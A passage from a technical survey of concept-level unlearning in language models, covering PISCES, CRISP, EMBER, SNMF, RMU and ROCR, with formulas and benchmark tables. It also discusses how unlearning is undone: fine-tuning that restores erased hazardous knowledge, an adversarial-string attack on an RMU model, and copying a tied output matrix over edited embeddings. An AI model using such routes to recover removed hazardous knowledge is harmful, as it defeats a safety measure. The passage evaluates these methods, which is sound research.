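The usual explanation for mixed vectors is that a model represents far more ideas than it has dimensions. The running vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries and each MLP layer has 9,216 value vectors, yet the model can write about many thousands of people, places and subjects. It can represent them all if each idea has its own direction and the directions overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few of the ideas come up in any one passage. A direction doesn't have to line up with a single value vector, so an idea can be spread over several vectors that also contain parts of other ideas.

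A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training minimises

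$$\|\hat{h} - h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_f z_f$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the total activation, which pushes most activations to zero, so the network represents each vector with only a handful of features. For example, it might represent one vector as 2 times a "heroin" direction plus 1.5 times an "organised crime" direction. Setting the 2 to zero and decoding the rest gives a vector that still promotes words about crime but no longer promotes "heroin".

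In practice, the vector an SAE rebuilds always differs a little from the original, and no part of the loss refers to human concepts. Training often produces features that people can name, but doesn't guarantee them.

### PISCES

PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept Erasure; Gur-Arieh et al., EMNLP 2025) uses existing public SAEs trained on the outputs of every MLP layer. Each output is a weighted sum of the layer's value vectors, so the directions that describe the outputs should also describe those vectors.

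The first step is to find the concept's features. For the culture of Greece, the researchers ranked the words in the Wikipedia article by how distinctive they were and picked three tokens by hand, "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". They added spelling variants and tokens with similar embeddings, such as "Athenian" and the German "griech". A feature became a candidate if more than four of the tokens at the top or bottom of its vocabulary projection were on the list. A person then reviewed the candidates, usually for less than a minute, and kept a feature that promoted "Greek", "Greece" and "grecque" but rejected one that promoted "Greece" along with "Italians", "Egyptians" and "Tajikistan". Finally, the researchers dropped any feature whose removal seriously hurt performance on a validation sample of MMLU questions.

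The second step is to choose which value vectors to edit. Applying the encoder matrix to a value vector $v_i$ gives a number $m_f^i$ for how strongly it contains feature $f$. Write $\hat{m}_f$ for the highest such number in the layer. PISCES edits a vector if, for at least one of the concept's features,

$$m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat{m}_f$$

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Editing every vector would be more thorough, but each rebuilt vector contains a small error, and thousands of small errors can harm the model.

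The third step changes the numbers that passed the threshold and leaves the others alone:

$$\bar{m}_f^i = -\mu\,\hat{m}_f$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector, which replaces the original in the model. (The sign is reversed for features that suppress the concept, and for vectors that the model mostly uses with a negative coefficient.)

Setting the factor μ to zero would delete the feature, but the researchers searched over values from 4 to 50. If the strongest vector contains the feature at 0.6, then with μ = 10 every edited vector ends up with −6. The matching keys still activate when Harry Potter comes up, and the layer then strongly suppresses words about him. PISCES therefore does more than delete the feature, and low accuracy afterwards could partly reflect this suppression.

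### How well PISCES forgets

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, uranium and guns, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with ELM, RMU, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and tried 100 combinations of settings for every method on every concept. Each concept had 50 open questions, and another language model judged the answers. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept after filtering out sentences that might contain an answer. All the results are percentages of the original model's score:

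| Model and method | Concept accuracy | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
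| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

None of the baselines is a sequence-likelihood objective such as gradient ascent or NPO, and ELM, by Gandikota and colleagues, is also a concept-level method. These results therefore can't show whether PISCES forgets more or does less damage than sequence-likelihood objectives.

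The abstract of the published version reports gains of up to 31% in specificity (how well other knowledge is preserved) and up to 41% in robustness to relearning. The gains depend heavily on the baseline. On similar subjects, PISCES scores 30 points higher than ELM in Gemma, but only 7 points higher than RMU in Gemma and 1 point higher in Llama. In Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally on everything except relearning, where PISCES does much better. Even so, fine-tuning on text without the answers raised accuracy after PISCES from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable.

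The edited models usually gave fluent but wrong answers. Asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, Gemma said "Lionel" instead of "Lucius", and a question about golf courses got a reply about pool tables. This is a clear improvement on the gibberish that followed Needle's random noise. However, the same method also led Gemma to state that the main psychoactive compound in cannabis is choline, and a user would have no reason to suspect that somebody had edited the model.

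Erasing one concept from Gemma with PISCES took about a fifth as much computation as with ELM or RMU. Erasing ten took about a fiftieth as much, because PISCES can reuse the features' token rankings for every concept. These estimates exclude the considerable computation needed to train the SAEs.

### CRISP

Earlier SAE methods subtracted features while the model was running. This leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can skip the subtraction. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025; published at ACL 2026) uses fine-tuning to make the change permanent.

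CRISP (Concept Removal via Interpretable Sparse Projections) chooses features by comparing two collections of text. For hazardous biology, the target collection held 5,000 abstracts on expert-level virology, and the retain collection held 5,000 on general biology. The researchers ran both through the model, with SAEs attached to the residual stream at several layers, and computed two numbers for each feature. The first is the difference in how many tokens activate it:

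$$\Delta\phi_f = \phi(f, D_f) - \phi(f, D_r)$$

The second is the ratio of its total activation $A$ on the two collections, with a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\rho_f = \frac{A(f, D_f)}{A(f, D_r) + \varepsilon}$$

CRISP takes the features with the largest differences in activation between the target and retain texts, then keeps those whose ratio exceeds a threshold. If a feature is active on 9,000 target tokens and 8,500 retain tokens, it probably represents something that all biology texts share, and its difference and ratio will both be small. This comparison serves much the same purpose as ELM's expert and novice prompts, but here the boundary of the concept depends on which documents the researchers put in each collection.

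Fine-tuning then reduces the activation of the chosen features on the target texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{unlearn} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_f}\left[\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[z_f^{(t)}\right] + \lambda c_t\right]$$

Here $z_f^{(t)}$ is the activation of feature $f$ at token $t$, and $c_t$ is the average activation of all features at that token. A second loss keeps the model's internal vectors on the retain texts close to the original ones. A third does the same in the final layer for 20 harmless sentences about the subject, such as an explanation of how vaccines work. Training changes only low-rank adapters. The SAE stays fixed, is used only to measure activations, and can be discarded after training.

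Unlike a text-based loss, this loss doesn't depend on whether the model correctly predicts the next word of an abstract. It is also more selective than RMU, which moves the entire internal vector on the target texts.

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with ELM and RMU, trying 200 combinations of settings for each. As with PISCES, there was no sequence-likelihood baseline. On the biology questions in WMDP, they found:

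| Model and method | Hazardous biology (%) | School and college biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
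| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

The results for school and college biology are the most impressive, because an imprecise method would probably damage this knowledge first. CRISP lost less than three points in Llama, where RMU lost nine, and less than one in Gemma, where RMU lost six and a half.

CRISP's lead was smaller on cybersecurity and Harry Potter. On cybersecurity, all three methods cut Llama's accuracy to between 29% and 34% and roughly preserved its accuracy in school and college computer science. On Harry Potter, CRISP removed the most knowledge from both models, but RMU had the better combined score in Llama because its output was more fluent. ELM removed less biology knowledge here than in its developers' own tests on a slightly older Llama of the same size, so it may have been run with unsuitable settings. The fluency scores may favour CRISP a little, since Claude Sonnet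 4 both rated the output and wrote the 20 sentences that CRISP trains on.

### EMBER

PISCES does not edit the embeddings, although the embedding of a token such as "Hogwarts" must contain some information about what the word means. Suslik and colleagues suspected that this leftover information makes an erased concept easier to relearn. EMBER (Embedding Erasure) removes that information and is meant to supplement a method that edits the MLP layers.

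The edit starts with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from Wikipedia in general. The embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences form a matrix, with one column per token, which EMBER approximates as the product of two smaller matrices:

$$E^{\top} \approx ZY$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature, a direction that several embeddings share. The entry $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the embedding of token $t$. The algorithm uses 100 features for Gemma and 200 for Llama, and finds them by alternately solving for $Z$ with $Y$ fixed and for $Y$ with $Z$ fixed. After each update of $Y$, it keeps the largest 1% of each feature's entries and sets the rest to zero, so every feature belongs to a small group of tokens.

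Next, EMBER scores how concentrated each feature is on the concept. Let $T_C$ be the tokens that occur only in the concept sentences, and $T_N$ those that occur only in the neutral ones. The score is the average size of the feature's entries in the first group divided by the average in the second:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\frac{1}{|T_C|}\sum_{t \in T_C}|Y_{i,t}|}{\frac{1}{|T_N|}\sum_{t \in T_N}|Y_{i,t}|}$$

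To be selected, a feature must score above 2, and a language model must classify its tokens as belonging to the concept. On average, only 1.7 features per concept pass both tests in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama. The Harry Potter concept has one such feature in each model.

The factorisation splits every embedding into a part that comes from the concept's features, $F_C$, a part that comes from other features, and an error $\varepsilon_t$:

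$$e_t = \sum_{i \in F_C} Y_{i,t}\,z_i + \sum_{i \notin F_C} Y_{i,t}\,z_i + \varepsilon_t$$

EMBER subtracts the first part, multiplied by a strength δ:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F_C} Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

The edited embedding of "Harry" keeps what it shares with other first names but loses what it shares with "Hogwarts". This explains how Gemma could lose its knowledge of Harry Potter and still describe Prince Harry. The edited model output "Please provide me with the context!" when asked for the main character in Harry Potter.

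The edit applies only to tokens in $T_C$ that contain one of the concept's features. There were between 31 and 86 such tokens per concept in Gemma and between 22 and 174 in Llama, at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Which tokens qualify depends partly on which words happen to appear in the 300 neutral sentences. If one of those sentences had mentioned somebody called Harry, EMBER would not have edited that token.

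As in PISCES, the best strength is well above what removal requires. Setting δ = 1 removes the concept's part, but forgetting kept improving quickly up to a δ of about 50, which leaves 49 times the original amount with the sign reversed. This tends to break tokens that mean little outside the concept. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. When they erased Halloween from Gemma with CRISP and EMBER together, the model answered a question about ghosts by explaining the letter "A". Methods that leave the embeddings unchanged also produced incoherent answers mainly for words specific to the concept, so EMBER isn't the only cause.

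A control experiment shows that the direction of EMBER's edit matters. Llama originally answered 84.4% of multiple-choice questions about the concepts correctly, and EMBER reduced this to 45.8%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary reduced accuracy only to 69.6%, and adding random noise to them reduced it only to 76.9%. EMBER's result is still far above the chance level of 25%, so it needs to be combined with another method.

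### Factorising the MLP layers

Suslik and colleagues also built a partner that needs no SAE, using a technique from *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025). It is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, or SNMF. A neuron here means one key in an MLP layer together with its value vector. For each layer, the researchers record how strongly every neuron responds to every token in the 600 sentences and factorise the resulting matrix:

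$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of neurons that tend to respond together. Because the entries of $Y$ can't be negative, features can't cancel one another out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Each feature keeps only its strongest 1% of neurons, about 90 in a layer of Gemma.

A group of neurons isn't yet something to remove from the weights. Adding up the value vectors of the group, weighted by the entries in $Z$, gives the direction that the feature writes to the residual stream. Doing the same with the keys gives the direction it responds to. Scaling both to length 1 gives $f^{out}$ and $f^{in}$, and the edit reduces the presence of these directions in each selected neuron $j$:

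$$v_j \leftarrow v_j - \delta\,(v_j \cdot f^{out})\,f^{out}, \qquad k_j \leftarrow k_j - \delta\,(k_j \cdot f^{in})\,f^{in}$$

With δ = 1, the edited value vector has no component along $f^{out}$. Changing the keys alone caused more forgetting than changing the value vectors alone, but it would have left the stored content in place, so the researchers changed both. The edit changes less than 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma and less than 5% in Llama.

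### Relearning

Suslik and colleagues tested how much knowledge would return when they fine-tuned all the weights of each edited model on paragraphs that were about the concept but didn't contain the tested answers. They covered 18 concepts and used multiple-choice questions, on which most of these methods had caused less forgetting than on open ones. Before editing, Gemma answered 73.3% of the questions correctly and Llama 84.4%.

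| Method | Llama, after erasure (%) | Llama, after relearning (%) | Gemma, after erasure (%) | Gemma, after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

RMU had reduced Llama's accuracy to chance, but fine-tuning restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, and an even larger share for CRISP. CRISP's changes persist in the sense that they are part of the weights, but that doesn't make the knowledge hard to recover. With EMBER added, relearning restored a little over a third of the lost accuracy for RMU and just under half for CRISP. SNMF with EMBER, the full factorisation method, ended at 35% accuracy after relearning, half the score of RMU without EMBER and ten points above chance.

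The results are less clear in Gemma. After relearning, RMU scored nine points lower with EMBER than without it, but the gap was more than 13 points before relearning, so the gain came from forgetting more initially rather than from slower recovery.

The embedding edit accounts for only part of the robustness. In a repeat with five concepts and five random seeds, Llama relearned to 54% after SNMF alone, 53% after EMBER alone and 41% after both, compared with 68% for RMU and 74% for CRISP. Both direct edits seem to resist relearning better than the two fine-tuning methods, possibly because they change particular weights a lot, and a short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate can't easily reverse that. A longer attack might narrow the gap. Suslik and colleagues found that recovery for RMU and CRISP leveled off by the second pass over the text, but that doesn't show what would happen with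 a higher learning rate or more text.

Some models, including Gemma, use the same matrix for the embeddings and the output scores. EMBER changes only the embeddings, because even small changes to the output matrix badly damaged the generated text. An attacker who knew this could undo even a careful edit by copying the intact output matrix over the edited embeddings. Suslik and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work on most modern models, which keep the two matrices separate.

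### What happens when the features are poor

All of these methods depend on finding features that match the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated every feature they had used in Gemma for whether it represented the target or something broader. For golf and Harry Potter, all the features matched, and accuracy fell to about 4% of its original level. None matched for uranium, where the best available features also promoted "nuclear", "radioactive" and "isotope", and Gemma kept 37% of its original accuracy. Across the eleven concepts, better matches correlated with lower accuracy (−0.72), and using more features correlated with lower MMLU scores (−0.64). Removing guns took 17 features, the most of any concept, and lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 15%.

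However, good features didn't make the erasure last. All nine golf features were rated clear and accurate, but after relearning, Gemma was back to 77% of its original accuracy on golf. This is consistent with PISCES suppressing some knowledge that other parts of the model still hold.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, offer an explanation for why SAEs miss narrow targets. Under simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction error is a sum over concepts,

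$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the energy of concept $j$, meaning how much the activations vary because of it, and $C_j$ is the share of that energy that the SAE captures. In a small Qwen model that had learned the TOFU authors, the three main background directions had about 329 times as much energy as the three main directions left over for the authors to be forgotten. With a gap that large, capturing 1% more of the background reduces the loss more than three times as much as capturing the target completely. The SAE therefore has little reason to give one obscure author a feature of their own. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes a related problem in image generators, where correlated concepts share features and suppressing one of them harms the others.

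Zehavi and colleagues changed SAE training so that it also rewards features that stay active across many rewordings of facts about one author but not on other text. For the best five features per author, average activation on the target rose from 1.9 to 24.5 times the background level. On TOFU, subtracting ordinary SAE features made the models much less useful, while the new features gave results competitive with RMU and with gradient difference, a sequence-likelihood objective. Such direct comparisons between feature-based and text-based methods are rare, and PISCES and CRISP don't make the change to the SAE that produced this result. The models were small, though, and the method filters activations while the model runs, so it leaves the knowledge in the weights.

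A suitable SAE often doesn't exist, and *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) lists specialised subjects and proprietary models as likely gaps. Factorisation avoids the need for one by finding new features for each concept in a few seconds. It also worked much better on embeddings. When Suslik and colleagues applied a public SAE to Gemma's embeddings, they found usable features for only four of eight concepts. The SAE's features for Harry Potter concerned magic and witchcraft in general, while EMBER's feature grouped "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort". But factorisation is sensitive to the number of features. Doubling it from 200 to 400 in Llama raised the accuracy that remained on eight concepts after unlearning from 28% to 54%.

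### Who decides what a feature means

To choose features, PISCES relies on a person to read the lists of tokens, EMBER and SNMF rely on a language model, and CRISP relies on activation statistics alone. Each approach can go wrong. CRISP selected one Gemma feature with an automatic label about flowers and another with a label about financial crises, but the first also responded to texts about viral replication, and the second to texts about poisoning and terrorism. Somebody reading the labels would probably have rejected both and missed part of what the model uses to process hazardous biology. However, CRISP also selected a feature for vaccines and immunisation, which most people would want to keep.

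Suslik and colleagues labelled features automatically in two steps. The model first described a feature's tokens without being told the target concept, then judged whether the description matched the concept. This was a sensible precaution, since a model that has just read "Harry Potter" may link any mention of magic to him. Even so, one feature that the model accepted with 99% confidence had "Ministry", "Defence", "Order" and "Chamber" among its top tokens. Together these words suggest Harry Potter, but a feature that responds to them could also matter for writing about governments.

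EMBER edits only tokens that occur in English sentences, so, as Suslik and colleagues acknowledge, the concept would remain accessible through tokens in other languages. PISCES may do somewhat better because its features can promote related words in several languages at once, such as "Greek", "griech" and "grecque". But Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked their questions only in English, so it isn't clear how much someone asking in French or German could still get out of the edited models.

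## Replacing the model's internal representation of a concept

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR) change the vector that the model computes when it processes text about the concept, which gives the later layers the wrong input. RMU pushes this vector towards a random one, while ROCR turns it into the vector for something else. Unlike PISCES, CRISP and EMBER, neither method needs features that match the concept.

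### Pushing activations towards a random vector

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU alongside the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU was meant to remove a whole subject using only a sample of texts about it and none of the test questions. The biology forget set contained PubMed papers that the question writers had also used, so the test covers much of the same material as the training texts. The cybersecurity forget set contained documents from GitHub.

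The forget loss compares the running vector at every token with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the running vector at token $t$ after a chosen layer, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the passage, $u$ is a random vector of length 1, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The retain loss keeps the vectors for other texts close to those of the original model:

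$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_{ref}(t)\|_2^2\right]$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{forget} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}$. For Zephyr-7B, the researchers computed both losses at layer 7, with $c$ = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They trained only the MLP weights in layers 5 to 7, for at most 500 updates. For the 34-billion-parameter Yi model, they used layer 15 and $c$ = 300.

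Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, point out that the average squared distance over $m$ forget tokens splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|h_j - c\,u\|_2^2 = \|\bar{h} - c\,u\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|h_j - \bar{h}\|_2^2$$

The first part moves the average vector $\bar{h}$ to the target, and the second pulls all the vectors together. If training reduced both to zero, the chosen layer would pass on the same vector for "virus" as for "the", and the later layers could not distinguish the two words.

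Li and colleagues suggest that the length of the vectors matters too, because later layers process unusually long ones poorly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues mathematically that the push makes the model less confident in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also finds that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Its variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of the original vector and works in most layers.

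Li and colleagues tested Yi-34B with an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will make a model answer a dangerous question. The original model answered within 50 steps, while the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Small classifiers trained on the RMU models' internal vectors also identified the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But when the researchers fine-tuned an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set, its accuracy recovered.

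### Does RMU target a concept?

Unlike a sequence-likelihood objective, RMU's loss doesn't involve next tokens. But it gives every token in a forget passage the same target, so it doesn't separate expert virology from the ordinary words around it. The choice of passages therefore defines what the model should lose.

An earlier version of the method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), tried to make this distinction by pushing the vectors in a direction typical of a novice, much as ELM compares an expert with a novice. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it made the vectors longer, and that a random direction did just as well. In ELM, by contrast, the expert-novice comparison clearly mattered for biology.

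The direction has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this in a related variant of RMU and reports that one fixed random vector lowered Zephyr's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, unlearning failed because the pushes in different directions cancelled out. The entries of RMU's random vector are also all positive, so any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

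*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's direction for giving no control over meaning. It proposes pushing hardest on the dimensions that matter most for the forget texts. But the replacement direction is still random, with entries of +1 or −1, so any extra precision must come from how the method weights the dimensions.

RMU's forgetting extends beyond the training texts, since training on prose brought Zephyr close to chance on the multiple-choice biology questions. Both before and after unlearning, the model's accuracy on these public questions was similar to its accuracy on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues considered too sensitive to publish. The damage was also selective, since accuracy on questions about chemical weapons, which RMU had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%.

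The model nevertheless lost knowledge beyond hazardous biology. Its accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 63.2% on college biology, but it fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on introductory virology, which is about what guessing would give. The researchers had collected general biology texts for the retain set but used Wikipedia articles instead, because RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets had little in common. Similar texts risked teaching the model the forgotten material again. The retain set therefore contained little to distinguish ordinary virology from hazardous biology.

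Shkabrii and colleagues ran a more precise test, using 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They trained a small Llama model on both facts about everyone, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people but keep their majors. RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to chance, but accuracy on majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. Tuning RMU over different layers and settings didn't fix this. Their own method, which reduces how much information the final-layer vectors contain about the next tokens in the forget set, kept accuracy on majors at 97%. Its target depends more closely on the forget text than RMU's does, which probably helped because the request concerned only one attribute of each person.

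*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that unlearned models can also fail on ordinary questions that contain a token from the forget set, which is evidence that they react to individual words. If a method had isolated hazardous biology as a concept, one word should not make the model fail on a harmless question.

RMU is therefore only partly a concept-level method. It acts on the model's internal representations rather than its predictions, and its effects carry over to new questions about the subject. But the concept it removes is roughly whatever the forget texts have in common, except for what training on the retain texts preserves.

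### Redirecting Stephen King

ROCR uses a meaningful replacement instead of a random one, and calculates the change to the weights directly instead of training the model. In one example, Ye and colleagues redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump. When King's name appears in a question of any format, the edited layers should produce a representation of Trump, and the later layers should then retrieve facts about Trump.

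The calculation takes place inside an MLP layer, whose output is $Ws$, where the columns of $W$ are the layer's value vectors and $s$ is the list of their coefficients. ROCR changes $W$ so that the coefficients for King's name produce a different output.

The researchers run five sentences containing King's name through the model and record the coefficients at the last token of the name, "King", where the model is thought to gather what it knows about the person. They then take the average:

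$$s_K = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j$$

Averaging reduces the influence of the rest of each sentence. Next, they compute $m^*$, the output the layer would need to produce at this position for the model to represent King as Trump. The layer currently outputs $Ws_K$, so the edit has to add the difference, $m^* - Ws_K$.

Many different weight changes could supply it, and most would also disturb other text. ROCR therefore uses the 100,000 Wikipedia entries to find out which directions general text uses, and confines the change to the remaining ones. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a coefficient list that lies in those unused directions. For ordinary text with coefficients $s_0$, $Ps_0$ is close to zero. With Δ as the unknown change and λ ≥ 0 as an optional penalty on large changes, the problem is to minimise

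$$\|(W + \Delta P)\,s_K - m^*\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta P\|_2^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$\Delta P = \frac{(m^* - W s_K)\,(P s_K)^{\top}}{s_K^{\top} P s_K + \lambda}$$

In the numerator, the column vector $m^* - Ws_K$ is the shift from King to Trump. The row vector $(Ps_K)^\top$ detects King by measuring how closely a new list of coefficients resembles King's in the unused directions. The denominator scales the update so that King's own coefficients receive the whole shift when λ is zero and slightly less when λ is positive. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name, so each value vector changes by a multiple of the same shift.

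For any other text with coefficients $s$, the edited layer adds

$$(m^* - Ws_K)\cdot\frac{s_K^{\top}P\,s}{s_K^{\top}P\,s_K + \lambda}$$

The fraction determines how much of the shift the text receives. Suppose a layer has only three value vectors, ordinary text uses only the first, and λ is zero. If King's coefficients are (3, 2, 0), then $Ps_K$ is (0, 2, 0) and the denominator is 4. Ordinary text with coefficients (5, 0, 0) has no overlap with King's detector and gets none of the shift, while King gets all of it. Another name with coefficients (3, 1, 1) has an overlap of 2, so it gets half of the shift towards Trump. Because the edit uses the coefficients at "King", it could also damage what the model knows about other people with that surname. The damage depends on how well the earlier layers have separated Stephen King from Billie Jean King.

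### Speed

In the main experiments, Ye and colleagues applied the edit to layers 4 to 6. It took 21 seconds per person, compared with about 8 minutes for gradient ascent and 13 minutes for NPO. These times exclude the processing of the Wikipedia entries. A developer with a single deletion request would have to add that processing time, but one with thousands of requests could spread it over all of them.

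The main experiments used the first 100 of 200 target people and edited the model for only one person at a time, so they don't measure what happens when hundreds of edits accumulate in the same three layers. Later edits could interfere with earlier ones if the detectors for different names overlap.

### False statements about the target

If a model's representation of Stephen King is replaced with that of Donald Trump, the model may fluently give King's birth year as 1946, which is Trump's, whereas a model with no knowledge of King shouldn't be able to give a year at all. Ye and colleagues print several answers in which the edited model makes false claims about King. Many readers would notice such errors about a famous novelist. But if a private person asks a company to delete their data, the model might instead attribute somebody else's life to them, which could be worse than leaving the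 data alone.

Liu and colleagues dealt with the same problem in *Who's Harry Potter?* by averaging predictions over many replacement people. Making $m^*$ an average over many people might work for ROCR, but the later layers might not be able to use a vector that doesn't represent a specific person.

Redirection also makes forgetting harder to measure. King and Trump are both American, so even a perfectly redirected model would answer a question about King's nationality correctly. But if a multiple-choice question about King's birth year lists 1946, the year Trump was born, the redirected model should choose it every time. Accuracy could then fall below the 25% expected from guessing, and a score of exactly 25% might reflect a mixture of redirected and surviving facts. A good replacement would share as few facts with the target as possible but still be the same kind of thing, so that questions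 about the target also make sense for the replacement.

The facts about King are also probably still in the model. ROCR changes how three fairly early layers respond to his name, but not the value vectors in later layers, including any that promote his books or his home state. If something else produced King's original representation after layer 6, those later layers could still supply the facts.

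### Questions that don't use the name

The question "Who wrote *The Shining*?" is about Stephen King but doesn't name him. At the word "Shining", the coefficients probably have little in common with those for "King", so the edit adds almost nothing, and the model can still retrieve the book's author. The edit stops the model from using the name "Stephen King" to look up facts, but not from producing the name as an answer. In the terms of Yamashita and colleagues, ROCR should reduce edge accuracy (from the person to an attribute) much more than node accuracy (from a description to the person).

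The edit's effect on "When was the author of *The Shining* born?" is harder to predict. The model first has to identify the author, and if it does so after layer 6, the edited layers have already run, so the unedited layers could still retrieve 1947. If the model writes out its reasoning, however, it may generate King's name, and the edit would apply when the model processes that name as input.

Ye and colleagues report no test with descriptions of this kind. Five of the prompts they use to illustrate the edit are worded differently, but all contain "King". The best available evidence comes from *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026). It introduces a similar method, Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE), designed to remove everything about a person. CAE collects facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into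 prompts and adds paraphrases. For each prompt, it finds a shift that makes the model express uncertainty, while keeping the shifts for different prompts similar. It then writes these shifts into the MLP weights, again using the coefficients at the last token of the name. In case studies, CAE did relatively badly when a question didn't mention the name, for example when it used a synonym instead. ROCR probably has the same weakness, since it also detects the person at the last token of the name.

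CAE also provides a rare direct comparison between a name-based edit and text-based objectives. Han and colleagues erased 100 entities, one at a time, from two Llama models. They scored what each model still knew about the target using fill-in-the-blank questions, open questions and adversarial prompts, and scored its knowledge of closely related facts separately:

| Model and method | Target (lower is better) | Related facts (higher is better) |
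|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1, original | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.9 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 66.0 |
| CAE | 19.8 | 64.7 |

CAE made Llama 3 forget ten points more than NPO did, with almost the same loss of related knowledge. In Llama 3.1, CAE's lead shrank to less than three points, and it caused slightly more loss of related knowledge. In a smaller test on ten people with Llama 3, NPO with adversarial training came close to CAE's forgetting score (15.5 compared with 12.9) and preserved ten points more of the related knowledge (63.4 compared with 53.5). Editing at the name can therefore outperform ordinary NPO, but improving NPO's training removes much of the advantage. CAE aims to make the model uncertain rather than redirect it, so ROCR's results could differ.

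### Subjects without a single name

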